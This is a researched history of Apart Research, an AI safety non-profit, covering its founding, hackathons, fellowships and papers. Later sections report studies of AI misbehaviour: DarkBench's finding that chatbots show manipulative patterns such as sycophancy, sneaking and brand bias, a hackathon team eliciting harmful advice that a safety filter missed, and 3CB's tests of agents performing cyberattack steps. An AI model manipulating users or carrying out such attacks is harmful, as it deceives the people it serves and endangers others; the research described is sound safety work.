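# Apart Research: its founding in Denmark and its history since 2022

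## How Apart Research began in 2022 and who founded it

Apart Research is a small non-profit that brings new people into AI safety research. It runs weekend hackathons, where teams produce a short research report, and a part-time remote fellowship, where selected teams turn these projects into papers. Esben Kran started it in 2022, after working in games, data science and brain imaging. In early 2026, Apart Research reported totals of more than 6,000 participants, 55 events and 22 peer-reviewed papers.

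AI safety covers research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of the technical research concerns alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. The worry in 2022 centred on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of the intellectual work that humans do. In the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts' survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent saw a 5% chance that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly in the long run, such as by causing human extinction, and thought society should give safety research more priority. Few people did such research, and newcomers had trouble joining them. Most collaborations formed through personal networks that outsiders could not reach, according to *There should be an AI safety project board*, a forum post from early 2022.

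Money was easier to find, because effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how donations and careers can do the most good, had made AI risk one of its main causes, and its funders wanted new projects. The FTX Foundation's Future Fund opened in late February 2022 and gave more than 100 people, its "regrantors", budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to spend on projects they found. Its staff screened each proposal for possible harms and conflicts of interest and usually approved it within 72 hours. By mid-June the regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million, 60 of them in AI. The Long-Term Future Fund, another effective altruist funder, reported in April 2023 that it had given $316,000 in June 2022 to SERI MATS, an eight-week programme that pairs aspiring alignment researchers with mentors.

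Kran lists both funds among his backers but gives no sums or dates, so it is unclear who paid for Apart's first months. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the Future Fund, went bankrupt in November 2022. Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended two grants totalling $130,050 for Apart to host four hackathons.

### Kran's route to AI safety

In a biography that Apart Research hosts, Kran says he first co-founded an independent game studio, which won publishing deals with Xbox and Nintendo. He decided that games would not do the good he wanted, so he compared 14 technologies by how much each might matter and where he could contribute something of his own. His shortlist included AI safety, space colonisation, gene editing and extended reality. He passed over AI safety because AI seemed too "dual-use", or too easily used for harm as well as good,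 and chose brain-computer interfaces, which read signals from the brain and pass them to a machine.

He studied cognitive science, worked as a data science consultant and co-founded NeurotechX Denmark. At Aarhus University he set up a laboratory for functional near-infrared spectroscopy, a technique that shines light through the skull to track changes in blood oxygen. He also trained a neural network on brain recordings and adapted it to classify thoughts. In 2022 he went to the San Francisco Bay Area to try to enter the brain-computer interface industry.

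There he talked with AI safety researchers and entrepreneurs, who made him reconsider how soon AGI might arrive. So did his own work, where GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, was by then writing more than 15% of his code. He concluded that the technology would transform society and that safety had to come first, and he founded Apart. All of this comes from Kran's own later account, which doesn't give the month of the trip or the founding.

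In a forum comment on 31 March 2022, Kran replied to *There should be an AI safety project board*, gave an apartresearch.com email address, and wrote that "we" were already building something similar. A spreadsheet version was in progress, and a web app had a design and some early code. If the biography is right that the Bay Area trip came first, Apart began between January and the end of March 2022. Neither the biography nor Apart's later funding proposals give an exact founding or registration date. A funding page that Apart Research (2025) published in the first half of 2025 mentions "the past 2.5 years", which reaches back only to late 2022, but that figure accompanies a tally of hackathons and papers and probably counts from the start of the programmes.

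### AI Safety Ideas

The planned board became AI Safety Ideas, a website where anyone could browse or add research projects. Kran opened an early test version to the public on 17 October 2022, according to the date on LessWrong, a forum where much AI safety discussion takes place. A rougher version had already been online for about four months.

In the launch post, *AI Safety Ideas*, Kran described two ways for newcomers to enter the field. They could take a part-time course that ended in a small project, or go to London or Berkeley for about three months of full-time paid study and research. The courses attracted mostly beginners, while the full-time programmes were out of reach for people with jobs, families or visa problems, and for applicants who were rejected. Kran wanted a third way that took little time and was open to anyone, and hoped it would attract more senior people than the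 courses did.

At launch, the site was mainly a catalogue, with entries from users and from public sources such as Alignment Forum posts. Under a six-month roadmap, users would be able to attach hypotheses to an idea, add positive or negative results to each hypothesis, and find others interested in the same project or offer to mentor one. Funders would put bounties on particular results, paying for findings rather than proposals. By March 2023, reviewed results were to have DOIs, the permanent identifiers that journals give to papers.

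In the spring, people already disagreed about whether a missing website was the real obstacle. One commenter on the project-board proposal suspected that researchers kept their lists private because each project takes a lot of background knowledge and helping a stranger get started is a lot of work. The post's author added that people might fear a rival would take their idea. Kran thought the gap was "a platform to easily incentivize sharing ideas" and pointed to a recent Future Fund competition, to which people had readily submitted many ideas. But the competition paid for ideas and didn't require entrants to supervise anyone afterwards, so it does little to answer the commenter's concern. Apart's hackathons, which had mentors, judges and deadlines, came closer to addressing it than the board did.

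A self-described newcomer raised a different doubt under the launch post. Kran had called AI safety "pre-paradigmatic", meaning it had no agreed framework, but the ideas on the site were mostly about a single very capable system that pursues the wrong goal. The commenter said this left out the danger that quite narrow AI might pose long before AGI, and the conflicts between groups of people who each have AI, which aligning one system with one user does nothing about. A catalogue like this, the commenter worried, could settle the field's questions too early and put off people with other questions. Kran agreed that the platform was "definitely biased towards the existing paradigm" and would probably stay so for the first few months, but he hoped it would make new directions easier to explore. The bias was hard to avoid while so many entries came from the Alignment Forum. The roadmap's closest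 thing to a remedy was a plan to show the site to machine-learning researchers in two open online groups, EleutherAI and CarperAI.

At launch, Kran listed the risk that the site would not catch on. By mid-2023 it had become a minor part of Apart's work. Apart Research's *Six-month support for a Program Manager*, a request from that time that included funding for hackathons, mentions AI Safety Ideas once, as something Kran had developed. The 2024 and 2025 proposals don't mention it. Apart seems to have dropped the site without an announcement, and those proposals give no sign that the bounties or the hypothesis testing ever ran.

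### A forecast and a newsletter

In September 2022, Kran and two colleagues, Jonathan Rystrøm and Thomas Steinthal, wrote in *Safety timelines* that Apart would focus on "measuring and reporting the progress towards safe AGI", which is quite different from how it describes its purpose now.

The post came out of a summer meeting in London, where fourteen people drew on a whiteboard when they expected AGI. They then tried to do the same for a solution to alignment, but very few of them had ever thought about it. Those who gave a date ended up at 2037.

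The three authors built a small model on that figure. They treated the arrival of a solution as a bell curve centred on 2037 with a standard deviation of ten years, drew random dates from it, and compared them with dates drawn from a public forecast of AGI on the prediction site Metaculus. The solution came first in 58.73% of the draws. Next they collected 24 published estimates of "P(doom)", researchers' shorthand for the probability that AGI leads to catastrophe, which averaged 28.73%. They scaled that risk down for each year:

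adjusted risk = P(doom) × (1 − S × 0.9)

Here S is the probability that a solution exists by a given year, and 0.9 is the authors' guess at how likely a solution is to work. For 2037, S is one half, so the adjustment reduces the risk by 45%.

The two decimal places imply far more precision than the inputs support, since the date came from a handful of people at one meeting. The authors said that the bell curve was for illustration and asked readers to fill in a survey on how to measure progress. They also suggested that, for the problem to count as solved, a panel of 15 recognised experts would have to agree, with average confidence above a set bar such as 85%, that a proposed method would make transformative AI good for humanity.

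Commenters criticised the post's data. The post said that one researcher, Rohin Shah, had estimated a 30% risk if developers built AGI through "debate", a training method in which AI systems argue against each other. Shah called this misleading because the figure applied to a much more specific scenario, and said the risk for AGI built with debate in general might be something like 10%. Kran apologised and promised a correction. Another reader suggested starting from how long comparable research had taken elsewhere, for instance under old grants from US science agencies. Kran replied that Apart's next report would do much the same, using data on mathematics problems and solar cells. LessWrong's list of Apart posts includes no such report.

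The newsletter lasted longer. Apart had published short weekly videos on new safety research for seven weeks from early September, and in October it added a podcast and an email edition. In *Newsletter for Alignment Research*, Kran argued that existing newsletters examined theory in depth but nobody covered the week's events, and that relevant work on cybersecurity, legislation or robustness often appeared outside the channels that effective altruists read. Among the risks he listed was that a weekly pace would lead to misreadings of other people's work. By spring 2023 the series had reached *Apart Newsletter #28* and had a Spanish edition, and Apart had paused the videos.

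### Who counts as a founder

Apart's own pages differ on whether Kran is its founder or a co-founder. His biography calls him "founder", and the mid-2023 funding request says "Esben founded Apart". In a proposal from late 2024, Apart Research (2024) wrote that he "co-founded" it in 2022, and the 2025 funding page lists him as "Co-founder and advisor". None of these pages names a second founder. The 2024 proposal introduces Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, who by then ran Apart with Kran, only as co-director.

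Several other people worked with Kran in the first year or soon after:

- Jonathan Rystrøm co-wrote *Safety timelines*. In a forum comment Rystrøm disclosed that he worked "for Apart Research with Esben", which describes a member of staff or a close collaborator. He became a master's student at Oxford in September 2022, according to the Oxford Internet Institute.
- Thomas Steinthal was the third author of *Safety timelines*, and Kran thanked him in the launch post for AI Safety Ideas.
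- Sabrina Zaki appears in the same list of thanks, which gives no roles.
- Jonas Hallgren announced the first hackathon together with Kran in September 2022, as the author list on LessWrong shows.
- Fazl Barez was chief technology officer by mid-2023, while finishing a doctorate at Edinburgh and Oxford.

Any of them may have helped set up Apart. The "we" in Kran's comment of March 2022 suggests that he was already working with others. But a byline or an acknowledgment is weak evidence that someone founded Apart, and Kran is the only person described as a founder or co-founder on Apart's pages.

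### How Danish Apart is

Apart's connection to Denmark is through its people. Kran built his laboratory in Aarhus, and Rystrøm took his bachelor's degree in cognitive science at Aarhus University, according to his profile at Reuben College, Oxford. These links don't make Apart a product of the university, and Kran says he founded it only after he left for California. Apart's tie to Copenhagen is weaker. Kran has sat on the board of Effective Altruism Denmark, and he has since cited Apart, among other projects run by Danes, when defending the record of Copenhagen's effective altruists. The 2024 and 2025 budgets both include office costs but don't give the office's location.

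Formally, Apart operates through an American fiscal sponsor, Ashgro. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that receives and administers money for a project without charitable status of its own. The 2025 budget allocates $47,600 of $954,800 to Ashgro's accounting, legal support and "non-profit status retention". The mid-2023 funding request already included a line for fiscal sponsorship, so an arrangement of this kind dates back at least that far.

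No Danish association, foundation or company is named as Apart's legal body in these funding pages or in Apart's own documents. One may still exist, and an entry in the Danish business register would confirm it. Apart could operate without one because its programmes are remote-first, and an American sponsor suits a group that raises much of its money from American grantmakers. Apart's founder and some of his early circle can fairly be called Danish.

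## The hackathons and how they grew

Apart held its first hackathon over the weekend of 30 September 2022, about two weeks before Kran opened AI Safety Ideas to the public. The organisers ran it partly to test whether a weekend could produce real findings, give people some research experience, and become a way for many more people to enter the field. If it worked, they planned to repeat it on other topics.

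### How a weekend works

Apart picks a topic, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer. It supplies reading, project ideas and starter code. Ideally, a participant can copy the code, run it with two commands, and make small changes to turn it into an original project.

The timetable has changed little since the second hackathon, which was announced in *Join the interpretability research hackathon*. On Friday evening an expert gave a talk and people formed teams of up to six. They worked online or at a local site until Sunday afternoon, when each team submitted a PDF report on its findings and what they meant for AI safety. The judges then had four hours to judge the reports before the award ceremony. People who couldn't code or had only a few hours free were welcome. Participants in the first event had worked an average of 17 hours.

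In November 2022, participants did much of the judging. Each had to rate five assigned projects before choosing others to rate, and two judges made the final choice. Apart now recruits outside judges, who score each report from one to five on impact, execution and presentation. In the public rubric, level 3 means "solid hackathon work", and Apart expects no more than about 5–10% of projects to reach level 5 on any one measure. Judges also write a critique, which the team receives without the judge's name. Apart allows judges 20 to 30 minutes for each report. *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026) describes the work from a judge's side.

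Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026), planned for 11–13 December 2026, is about distinguishing autonomous AI agents from those steered by a person. It offers $8,000 in cash prizes, and anyone who refers a winner receives the same amount as the winner. Selected teams continue in the Apart fellowship.

### What a local host gets

Renan Araujo ran a local event in April 2023 for Condor Camp, which looks for Brazilian university students who might work on AI safety. Condor Camp had considered running its own hackathon, but finding good questions, speakers and mentors would have been too much work. Apart provided all of these, Araujo wrote under Apart Research's mid-2023 funding request. About 30 people took part in the event, which was technically an "ideathon" because its subject was AI governance. One former camper, who had not been working on governance, led a team, won an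 honorary prize and used the project to get into a fellowship. Erin Robertson, who hosted three of the hackathons in London, also said that mentoring and guiding participants took little effort.

Apart takes over most of the intellectual preparation, which was Condor Camp's bottleneck, but hosts still handle recruitment, catering and follow-up. In 2026 Apart ran a hackathon with 17 sites across Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, and the organiser in Colombia published full accounts in *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*. The site cost about $3,430, or $104 per attendee, and Apart paid about $3,030 of it. Apart also covered the prizes, judging and online platform centrally. The organiser, a political scientist with a full-time job, spent six weeks of unpaid evenings and weekends on the event and named organiser time as the main constraint.

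### The first three events

At the first hackathon, teams studied language models roughly as a psychologist studies people, by asking questions and analysing the answers. Twenty-nine people signed up, and 15 of them submitted seven projects, competing for $2,000 in prizes. A team that included Sabrina Zaki, one of Kran's early collaborators, gave GPT-3 false claims such as "Eggs are vegan". The model was less truthful when instructed to be agreeable as well as truthful. Another team wrote 123 prompts asking for harmful advice and rated 115 of the answers dangerous, while OpenAI's warning system flagged only 22. The team had no systematic way of generating prompts, so these figures can't give a general failure rate.

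The interpretability hackathon of 11–13 November was much larger. It had 147 sign-ups, and about 70 people submitted a total of 25 entries, according to *Results from the interpretability hackathon*. It had sites in Paris, London, Aarhus, Tallinn and Atlanta and offered $2,200 in prizes. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, gave the opening talk and judged with Kran.

One of the winning teams included Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, who later became Apart's co-director. The team tested ROME, a method for changing a single fact stored in a language model. After an edit that changed the Louvre's location to Rome, the model completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome". The team called such edits "loud facts". ROME's original test for unwanted side effects missed this one, so the team proposed a harder test. Nanda called the work a clever minimal example of a hole in ROME's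 metrics.

The third event, on testing AI systems, took place over the weekend of 16–18 December. Apart Research counted 63 sign-ups and 11 entries from 34 people. Prizes again came to $2,200. One team looked for "inverse scaling", where larger models do worse at a task than smaller ones. It tested models on counting letters, chaining premises and solving equations, and found inverse scaling on one task and a U-shaped curve, where performance fell and then recovered, on another. The organisers left one entry out of the published results because it could have helped someone do harm.

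Apart later said the Alignment Jam series began in November 2022, which leaves out the first event, even though Apart had already used the name in September. It never explained the later date, but it may have come to see the first weekend as a trial.

### The totals and where they disagree

All the running totals come from Apart. The newest are from its *About* page as of October 2026. Kamil, who runs Apart's operations, gave the April figures in the announcement *AIxBio Hackathon April 24-26*.

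| Date | Participants | Hackathons or events | Reports submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | over 900 | 13 | 168 |
| May 2025 | 3,500 | 42 | 485 |
| November 2025 | over 5,000 | 45 | 485 |
| Early 2026 | over 6,000 | 55 | not given |
| April 2026 | over 7,000 | over 55 | not given |
| October 2026 | over 8,700 | over 50 | over 1,700 |

Much of the growth since 2025 has come from larger events. Hackathons averaged about 70 participants in mid-2023 and about 110 by November 2025. That month, Apart Research said a new hackathon for 300 or more people would cost about $12,500 and could take two or three times as many participants with minimal extra spending.

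The details are less consistent. Apart put the number of reports at 485 in both May and November 2025, although it said it had run five hackathons since June. Those five must have produced reports, so the November figure was almost certainly out of date. Five more hackathons should also have brought the total number of hackathons to about 47, not 45. By the end of January 2026, Apart was advertising a total of 55 events, ten more in about two months, although its long-run pace was little more than one a month. Apart may count more things as "events" than as "hackathons". In the mid-2023 request, it counted 13 hackathons but "over 69 events", apparently because it counted each local site separately.

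It is also unclear who counts as a participant. In each of the first three events, about half of those who signed up submitted something, with two or three people per entry. By November 2025 the totals implied more than ten participants per report, even though teams in 2022 had at most six members. Even allowing for the out-of-date report count, that is hard to explain unless the totals include many people who signed up or attended without submitting. In Bogotá, 179 people applied, 33 came on the first day and 25 submitted a report. The number of reports is therefore a better measure of how much research the hackathons produce than the number of participants.

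### From its own events to partners' events

In a later comment on the mid-2023 request, Kran said Apart had supported further hackathons by working with existing AI safety institutions. The clearest example is the Code Red hackathon, which Apart held on 22–24 March 2024 with METR, a research group that tests whether AI models could become dangerous by acting on their own.

METR needed tasks, which are small software environments with instructions, to test what AI models can do. Apart Research's *Join the AI evaluation tasks bounty hackathon* suggested tasks such as hiding a server's network traffic and listing the staff who approve large purchases at 20 companies. METR paid $20 for a good idea and $200 for a good written specification. For a working task, it paid three times what a professional would earn for completing it, so a task that took a software engineer ten hours could bring in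 up to $4,500. Participants could split the payment with someone who tested the task for errors. METR staff held office hours, and Beth Barnes gave the opening talk.

Earlier teams had chosen their own questions and competed for a few prizes. This time, teams built tasks to METR's specification, so METR could use them directly. Apart later spoke of "hundreds of Tasks" from this work but did not say how many METR used.

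The same announcement refers to Apart's "other research sprints". Apart still called the series Alignment Jam in mid-2023, so the new wording came in between then and March 2024. No announcement gives an exact date for "Apart Sprints", the name Apart uses now. The old name remained in use on LessWrong, where the *Alignment Jam* page lists a hackathon announcement from May 2024.

The largest partnered event of 2025 was the Defensive Acceleration Hackathon, held on 21–23 November with BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses. Teams built prototypes to protect people from AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats. Apart reported more than 1,000 participants and 15 local groups, but it published those figures during the event, so they don't show how many people finished. BlueDot Impact's *DEF/ACC Hackathon* (2025) lists 156 attendees at the one-day San Francisco site. Apart Research's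 *Defensive Acceleration Hackathon* lists $10,000 in prizes, while Apart's November summary lists over $20,000, perhaps because sponsors joined late.

In 2026 the events became more specialised, and partners offered career opportunities as well as prizes. From 30 January to 1 February, Apart held a hackathon with Lucid Computing and the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing AI safety group. Participants built tools for checking whether AI developers follow rules or international agreements, for instance by verifying what hardware they use. The prize pool was only $2,000, but strong participants could go straight to job interviews at Lucid or have their applications for the institute's fellowship fast-tracked.

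The biosecurity hackathon of 24–26 April, held with BlueDot and Cambridge Biosecurity Hub, had four tracks, including screening orders for synthetic DNA and detecting outbreaks early. In *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues (2026) planned for more than 100 teams and more than 40 judges. Because the subject was risky, the organisers rejected tracks that would have directly stress-tested biosafety measures, and reviewed each submission for dangerous information before release. In 2023 Apart had mostly described marking or retracting unsafe projects afterwards, and reported two major cases.

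By September 2026, a single weekend hackathon could draw almost as many people as the first 13 combined. Schipper reports that the AI Incident Response Sprint, held with the French group CeSIA, had 971 sign-ups and 234 entries.

### How good the research is

Araujo donated to the hackathons but doubted the quality of their output. He thought their main benefit was finding and engaging people, and that concentrating on publication might be a mistake if the work was not very good. But he also thought that conferences and journals would give outside feedback, and that the prospect of a paper would motivate participants. He asked people with more technical expertise for their views.

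Kran replied that judges had generally been "pleasantly surprised" by the work, given the short time. He also argued that publishing was an underrated way to develop research because it sets deadlines and produces code, talks and a public write-up as well as a paper. His examples were papers that teams had finished after their hackathons, so they show what the best projects can become but are little evidence of what the usual entry is like.

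Comments on the early winners support both men. Alex Foote won a prize in November 2022 for an automated way to find what makes a neuron in a language model respond. Nanda called it "a really awesome project", but pointed out that the model reads from left to right, so changing words after the point where the neuron fires could have no effect, which made part of the method meaningless. The 2023 papers Kran cited to Araujo included work by Foote. In December 2022 an honourable mention went to a test of how well models resist training on bad data. A reader noticed that a model that couldn't learn anything and answered "42" to every question would get a perfect score.

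Schipper's marks are the best evidence on ordinary entries, though they cover only eight of the 234 reports at one event. Before corrections, they averaged 2.75 for impact, 2.38 for execution and 2.88 for presentation, all below the level for solid hackathon work. Five of the eight reports scored 1 or 2 for execution, and none scored a 5 in any category. Schipper thought two "stood up properly" and called this normal for a weekend. The marks may be slightly low, because on rereading, Schipper found that two early reports had deserved higher marks.

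Araujo was probably right about the typical report. That would matter more if Apart presented all 1,700 submissions as research, and it matters less if, as Apart now says, the hackathons serve to find a few promising teams and Apart publishes only their later work.

### What the surveys can show

After the first event, Apart reported that participants' estimates of their chance of working in alignment had risen by an average of 12.5%. For the second, the average estimate for working on interpretability rose from 52.5% to 60%, and for the third the estimate for working on AI safety rose by 10 percentage points. By mid-2023, Apart was reporting a rise of 9.15% across the series.

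It is unclear whether the 12.5% and 9.15% are percentage points or relative increases. The rise from 52.5% to 60%, for example, is 7.5 percentage points but a 14% relative increase. The questions also changed between events, so the falling numbers don't show that the hackathons became less persuasive.

The surveys suggest that people left more interested than they came. But only 28 people answered the second one, out of about 70 who had submitted work and 147 who had signed up, and those who enjoyed the weekend were probably more likely to reply. Respondents already put their chances above one half before the event, so many were leaning towards the field when they arrived. Apart had no comparison group, and the added interest may not last. Only people's later careers could show whether the hackathons had a lasting effect. In his replies to donors, Kran said that people had gone on to jobs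 at Apart, METR (then called ARC Evals) and Oxford, but that Apart had lacked the capacity to track everyone.

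## From hackathons to a research lab and incubator

In 2023 Apart started a fellowship, Apart Lab, for hackathon teams that seemed able to finish a full paper. The fellowship made Apart both a research lab that publishes under its own name and an incubator that helps outsiders finish their work. Fellows choose the question and sign as lead authors, while Apart's staff supervise and sometimes co-author. Fellows can also list Apart as their affiliation, according to its fellowship page, *A Global AI Safety Research Community* (as of May 2026). A paper can therefore count as both a fellow's achievement and Apart's research, which makes it hard to divide Apart's publication record between the two roles.

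Apart gives no starting month for the Apart Lab fellowship, but by mid-2023 Kran was describing it to donors under Apart Research's request for hackathon funding. The fellowship ran online for three to six months, and Apart provided a mentor, a project manager, internal review and deadlines. Apart Research counted 24 fellows in 2023, of whom ten had finished by about the end of the year. It asked donors for $1,000 per fellow in stipends for the next cohorts, but by default it now pays no stipends.

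### Who led the research

Fazl Barez, who was chief technology officer in mid-2023, led the research at first. Around December 2023, he described himself on his website as Apart's "Co-Director and Head of research" and as a research fellow at Oxford. Apart named only Kran and Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier as its leaders in a funding request from the turn of 2023–24, and Barez is missing from the staff list of late 2024. He now leads a technical safety governance lab at Oxford, and Oxford Martin School's *Dr Fazl Barez* lists "Co-Director and Advisor at Apart Research" as a past role. Neither he nor Apart gives a date for his departure, but he probably gave up the co-directorship around the turn of 2023–24 and stayed on for a time as an adviser.

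Hoelscher-Obermaier rose through Apart's programmes. He had a doctorate in experimental quantum physics and more than five years in startups as an AI research engineer and software developer, according to Mentoring Club's *Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier*. In November 2022 he and two teammates won a prize at the interpretability hackathon. Six months later he published a paper on the same problem with Kran and Barez, and by the turn of 2023–24 he was co-director. He ran Apart Lab and later became director of research. He appears as Jason Schreiber in some Apart papers, and Apart Research's late-2024 proposal lists him as "Jason Schreiber (Hoelscher-Obermaier)".

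The staff grew with the fellowship. For much of 2023 Apart had the equivalent of two full-time people. It then added another member of the leadership team, probably Hoelscher-Obermaier, and two half-time assistants, which brought it to four. By late 2024 it had eight. The new staff included Natalia Pérez-Campanero Antolín, who supervised research teams; Archana Vaidheeswaran, who coordinated the hackathons; and an engineer hired to help fellows scale up their experiments.

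| Date | Staff | Fellows | Peer-reviewed papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn of 2023–24 | 4 full-time equivalents | 24 in 2023 | 3 accepted |
| Late 2024 | 8 full-time equivalents | over 70 in 2024 | 13 since 2023 |
| November 2025 | about 4 full-time staff | 105 in total | 22 in total |

These counts all come from Apart. In late 2024 it hoped to support more than 200 fellows during 2025, but its figures imply that it added about 25 at most by November. The yearly figures add up to between 80 and 94 people by the end of 2024, depending on how many fellows from 2023 Apart counted again the next year, and the total in November 2025 was 105. Apart lost about half its staff in a funding crisis in 2025, and it had also made the fellowship harder to enter.

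### From a prize-winning entry to a paper

Hoelscher-Obermaier's hackathon team had found that facts edited with ROME could show up in unrelated sentences, but they had only a few striking examples. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) measured how common the problem was.

Researchers already used the CounterFact test, which contains 21,919 false statements to write into a model. One is that the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress, is English. The test then checks whether the edit has changed the model's answers about other people, with prompts such as "The native language of Montesquieu is". The model passes if it still gives "French" a higher probability than "English". The team made a harder version, CounterFact+, by putting the false statement in front of each of these prompts, so that the sentence about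 Montesquieu came right after the statement that Darrieux's mother tongue was English.

On GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, ROME's score fell from 79% on the old test to 33% on the new one, and the score of its successor, MEMIT, fell from 82% to 40%. The unedited model's score also fell, from 83% to 63%, so the misleading sentence itself explains part of the drop. But the two editing methods lost more than twice as many points as the unedited model, and the old test had missed nearly all of this difference.

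CounterFact also compares only two words, the correct one and the edited one. An edit that moves the Louvre to Rome can make "Vatican" more likely too, and the old test would overlook it. The team therefore added a measure that covers every possible next word:

NKL = Σ P(w) log(P(w) / P*(w))

Here P(w) is the original model's probability for the next word w, and P*(w) is the edited model's. The sum is zero if the edit changes nothing and grows as the two sets of probabilities become more different. This measure also rose sharply for ROME and MEMIT on the new test.

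The team tested only one edit at a time, although MEMIT's main advantage is that it can make thousands at once. The paper still appeared at ACL, a leading conference on language technology, and is a good example of the publishing route that Kran had defended to donors. The team made the observation at the hackathon, then spent several more months adding the controls and statistics.

### Studio

Hackathon teams originally went straight into the fellowship. In late 2024 Apart added a stage in between, the Studio, to make the process more efficient, as Apart Research later put it. A weekend is too short to show whether a team can keep working together, and a fellowship takes up a project manager's time for months. The Studio is a cheaper trial. These were the stages as of May 2026:

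| Stage | Length | Who gets in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackathon | a weekend | anyone | a short report |
| Studio | 2–3 weeks, then about 5 more | usually the top 5–20% of projects | a polished write-up, then a research proposal |
| Fellowship | 12–24 weeks | about 40% of Studio participants | a paper |

If the rates apply equally to teams and individuals, between 2% and 8% of hackathon projects reach the fellowship. Apart invites teams based on their reports, with no separate application form for the hackathon stage.

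The first weeks of the Studio are a second test. Teams have about two weeks to turn their report into a blog post, and Apart Research expects "a meaningful improvement". It suggests comparing the project with the most similar earlier work, adding samples and estimating uncertainty, but warns that improving their methods will probably take too long. Teams that pass write a research proposal, which can also serve as a grant application. They get guides, weekly progress forms and feedback sessions on request, but Apart Research's *Understanding Apart Lab Studio* describes the work as "self-driven". Apart may invite reliable people to join another team even if it rejects their proposal.

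Forty-five people had gone through the Studio by November 2025. At the 40% rate, about 18 would have advanced, which fits the small number of new fellows that year. Apart calls dropping teams along the way "a feature" because it can then spend more on the projects that look best.

The fellowship takes at least ten hours a week, so participants can keep their jobs. They have a median of 4.3 years of professional experience, and 74% are working professionals. This fits Kran's original aim of reaching people whom the full-time programmes left out.

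### Partnered fellowships

By May 2026 Apart was also running what it calls partnered fellowships. Experts from another organisation set the projects and mentor the teams for about 16 weeks, while Apart handles recruitment and project management, provides computing and helps with publication. A first pilot secured more than $70,000 in support for the teams.

Apart's partnered route doesn't require fellows to bring their own idea or earn their place at a hackathon, as its older rules did. Some partnerships still begin with a hackathon, but others recruit directly. For the Heron AI Security Fellowship, Apart asks applicants to rank three projects, explain their interest and share a sample of their work. Apart's May 2026 announcement, *Applications open for the Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship*, describes a programme with Atlas Computing on how to specify precisely what AI-written code should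 do and check that it does it. The programme takes at least eight hours a week and is unpaid by default, though applicants can request a stipend.

Apart gains expert mentors and perhaps a partner's money. In exchange, it gives up much of its say over what the teams study and acts mostly as an incubator. It also loses some of the openness of the hackathons, where a stranger without credentials could get in by doing good work over a weekend.

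Foresight Institute's *Jaime Raldua Veuthey*, a 2026 profile of Apart's current chief executive, describes a third format, an in-person fellowship in which researchers work full-time for six to eight weeks on AI safety projects relevant to security. This should produce results faster than part-time work, but it excludes many of the people for whom Apart designed the remote fellowship.

### DarkBench

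Apart's best-known paper also started at a hackathon. In May 2024 Jord Nguyen, Akash Kundu and Sami Jawhar submitted a project on "dark patterns", design tricks that steer users against their own interests, such as a subscription that is hard to cancel. They developed it with Kran and two others into a test for chatbots. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, looked for six patterns:

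- brand bias, or favouring the developer's own products
- user retention, or building a false sense of friendship
- sycophancy, or dishonestly reinforcing what the user already believes
- anthropomorphism, or presenting the chatbot as a person
- harmful generation, such as misinformation or advice on crime
- sneaking, or changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it

The team wrote sample prompts by hand and used language models to generate more in the same style, for a total of 660. They ran each prompt once on 14 models, producing 9,240 conversations. They also used three of the tested models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, to judge whether each conversation contained the pattern in question, and human experts reviewed samples of the judgments.

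On average, the judges found the pattern in 48% of conversations. Sneaking was the most common at 79%, and sycophancy the least common at 13%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest overall rate, 30%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B shared the highest, 61%. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. Models from the same company tended to have similar rates, and Kran and colleagues suggested that the rates may depend on a developer's policies and attitude to safety.

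The team wrote the prompts to provoke bad behaviour, so the 48% doesn't measure how often chatbots manipulate people in ordinary use. The team also tested the models without the private instructions that companies add to their own chatbots. Their claim in the abstract that some models "are explicitly designed to favor their developers' products" goes beyond their evidence, because they measured what models did, and a model can favour its maker without anyone having planned it. Google's Gemini, one of the three judges, was more lenient than the other two about brand bias in Gemini models.

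The paper was accepted as an oral presentation at ICLR 2025, one of the main machine-learning conferences, which Apart Research says placed it in the top 1.8%. Apart also says that because of the work, the EU AI Office, which oversees the most capable AI models under EU law, invited Kran to advise on tests for manipulation. Apart's research includes people from outside the organization. On this paper, Kran, Nguyen and Kundu gave Apart as their affiliation, Jawhar gave METR, and the other two authors were independent.

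### 3CB

*Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (Anurin, Ng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI agents could carry out the steps of a cyberattack without human help. It looks more like a lab's own project because Kran and Hoelscher-Obermaier co-authored it while they were co-directors.

Many earlier tests reused puzzles from hacking competitions. Models might have seen the answers in training, and nobody knew how much of an attacker's work the puzzles covered. The team therefore wrote 15 new challenges based on ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' techniques into 14 categories. The challenges covered every category at least once, but only a few of the catalogue's 637 techniques and sub-techniques.

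In each challenge, an agent types commands into a terminal connected to a small network of simulated computers, and wins if it finds a hidden piece of text. In one, it must scan a machine for a vulnerable service and use it to read a file. Anurin and colleagues ran 14 models at least ten times in each set-up. If a model succeeded even once, they counted it as capable of the task, because a well-funded attacker could probably get better results from it than they had.

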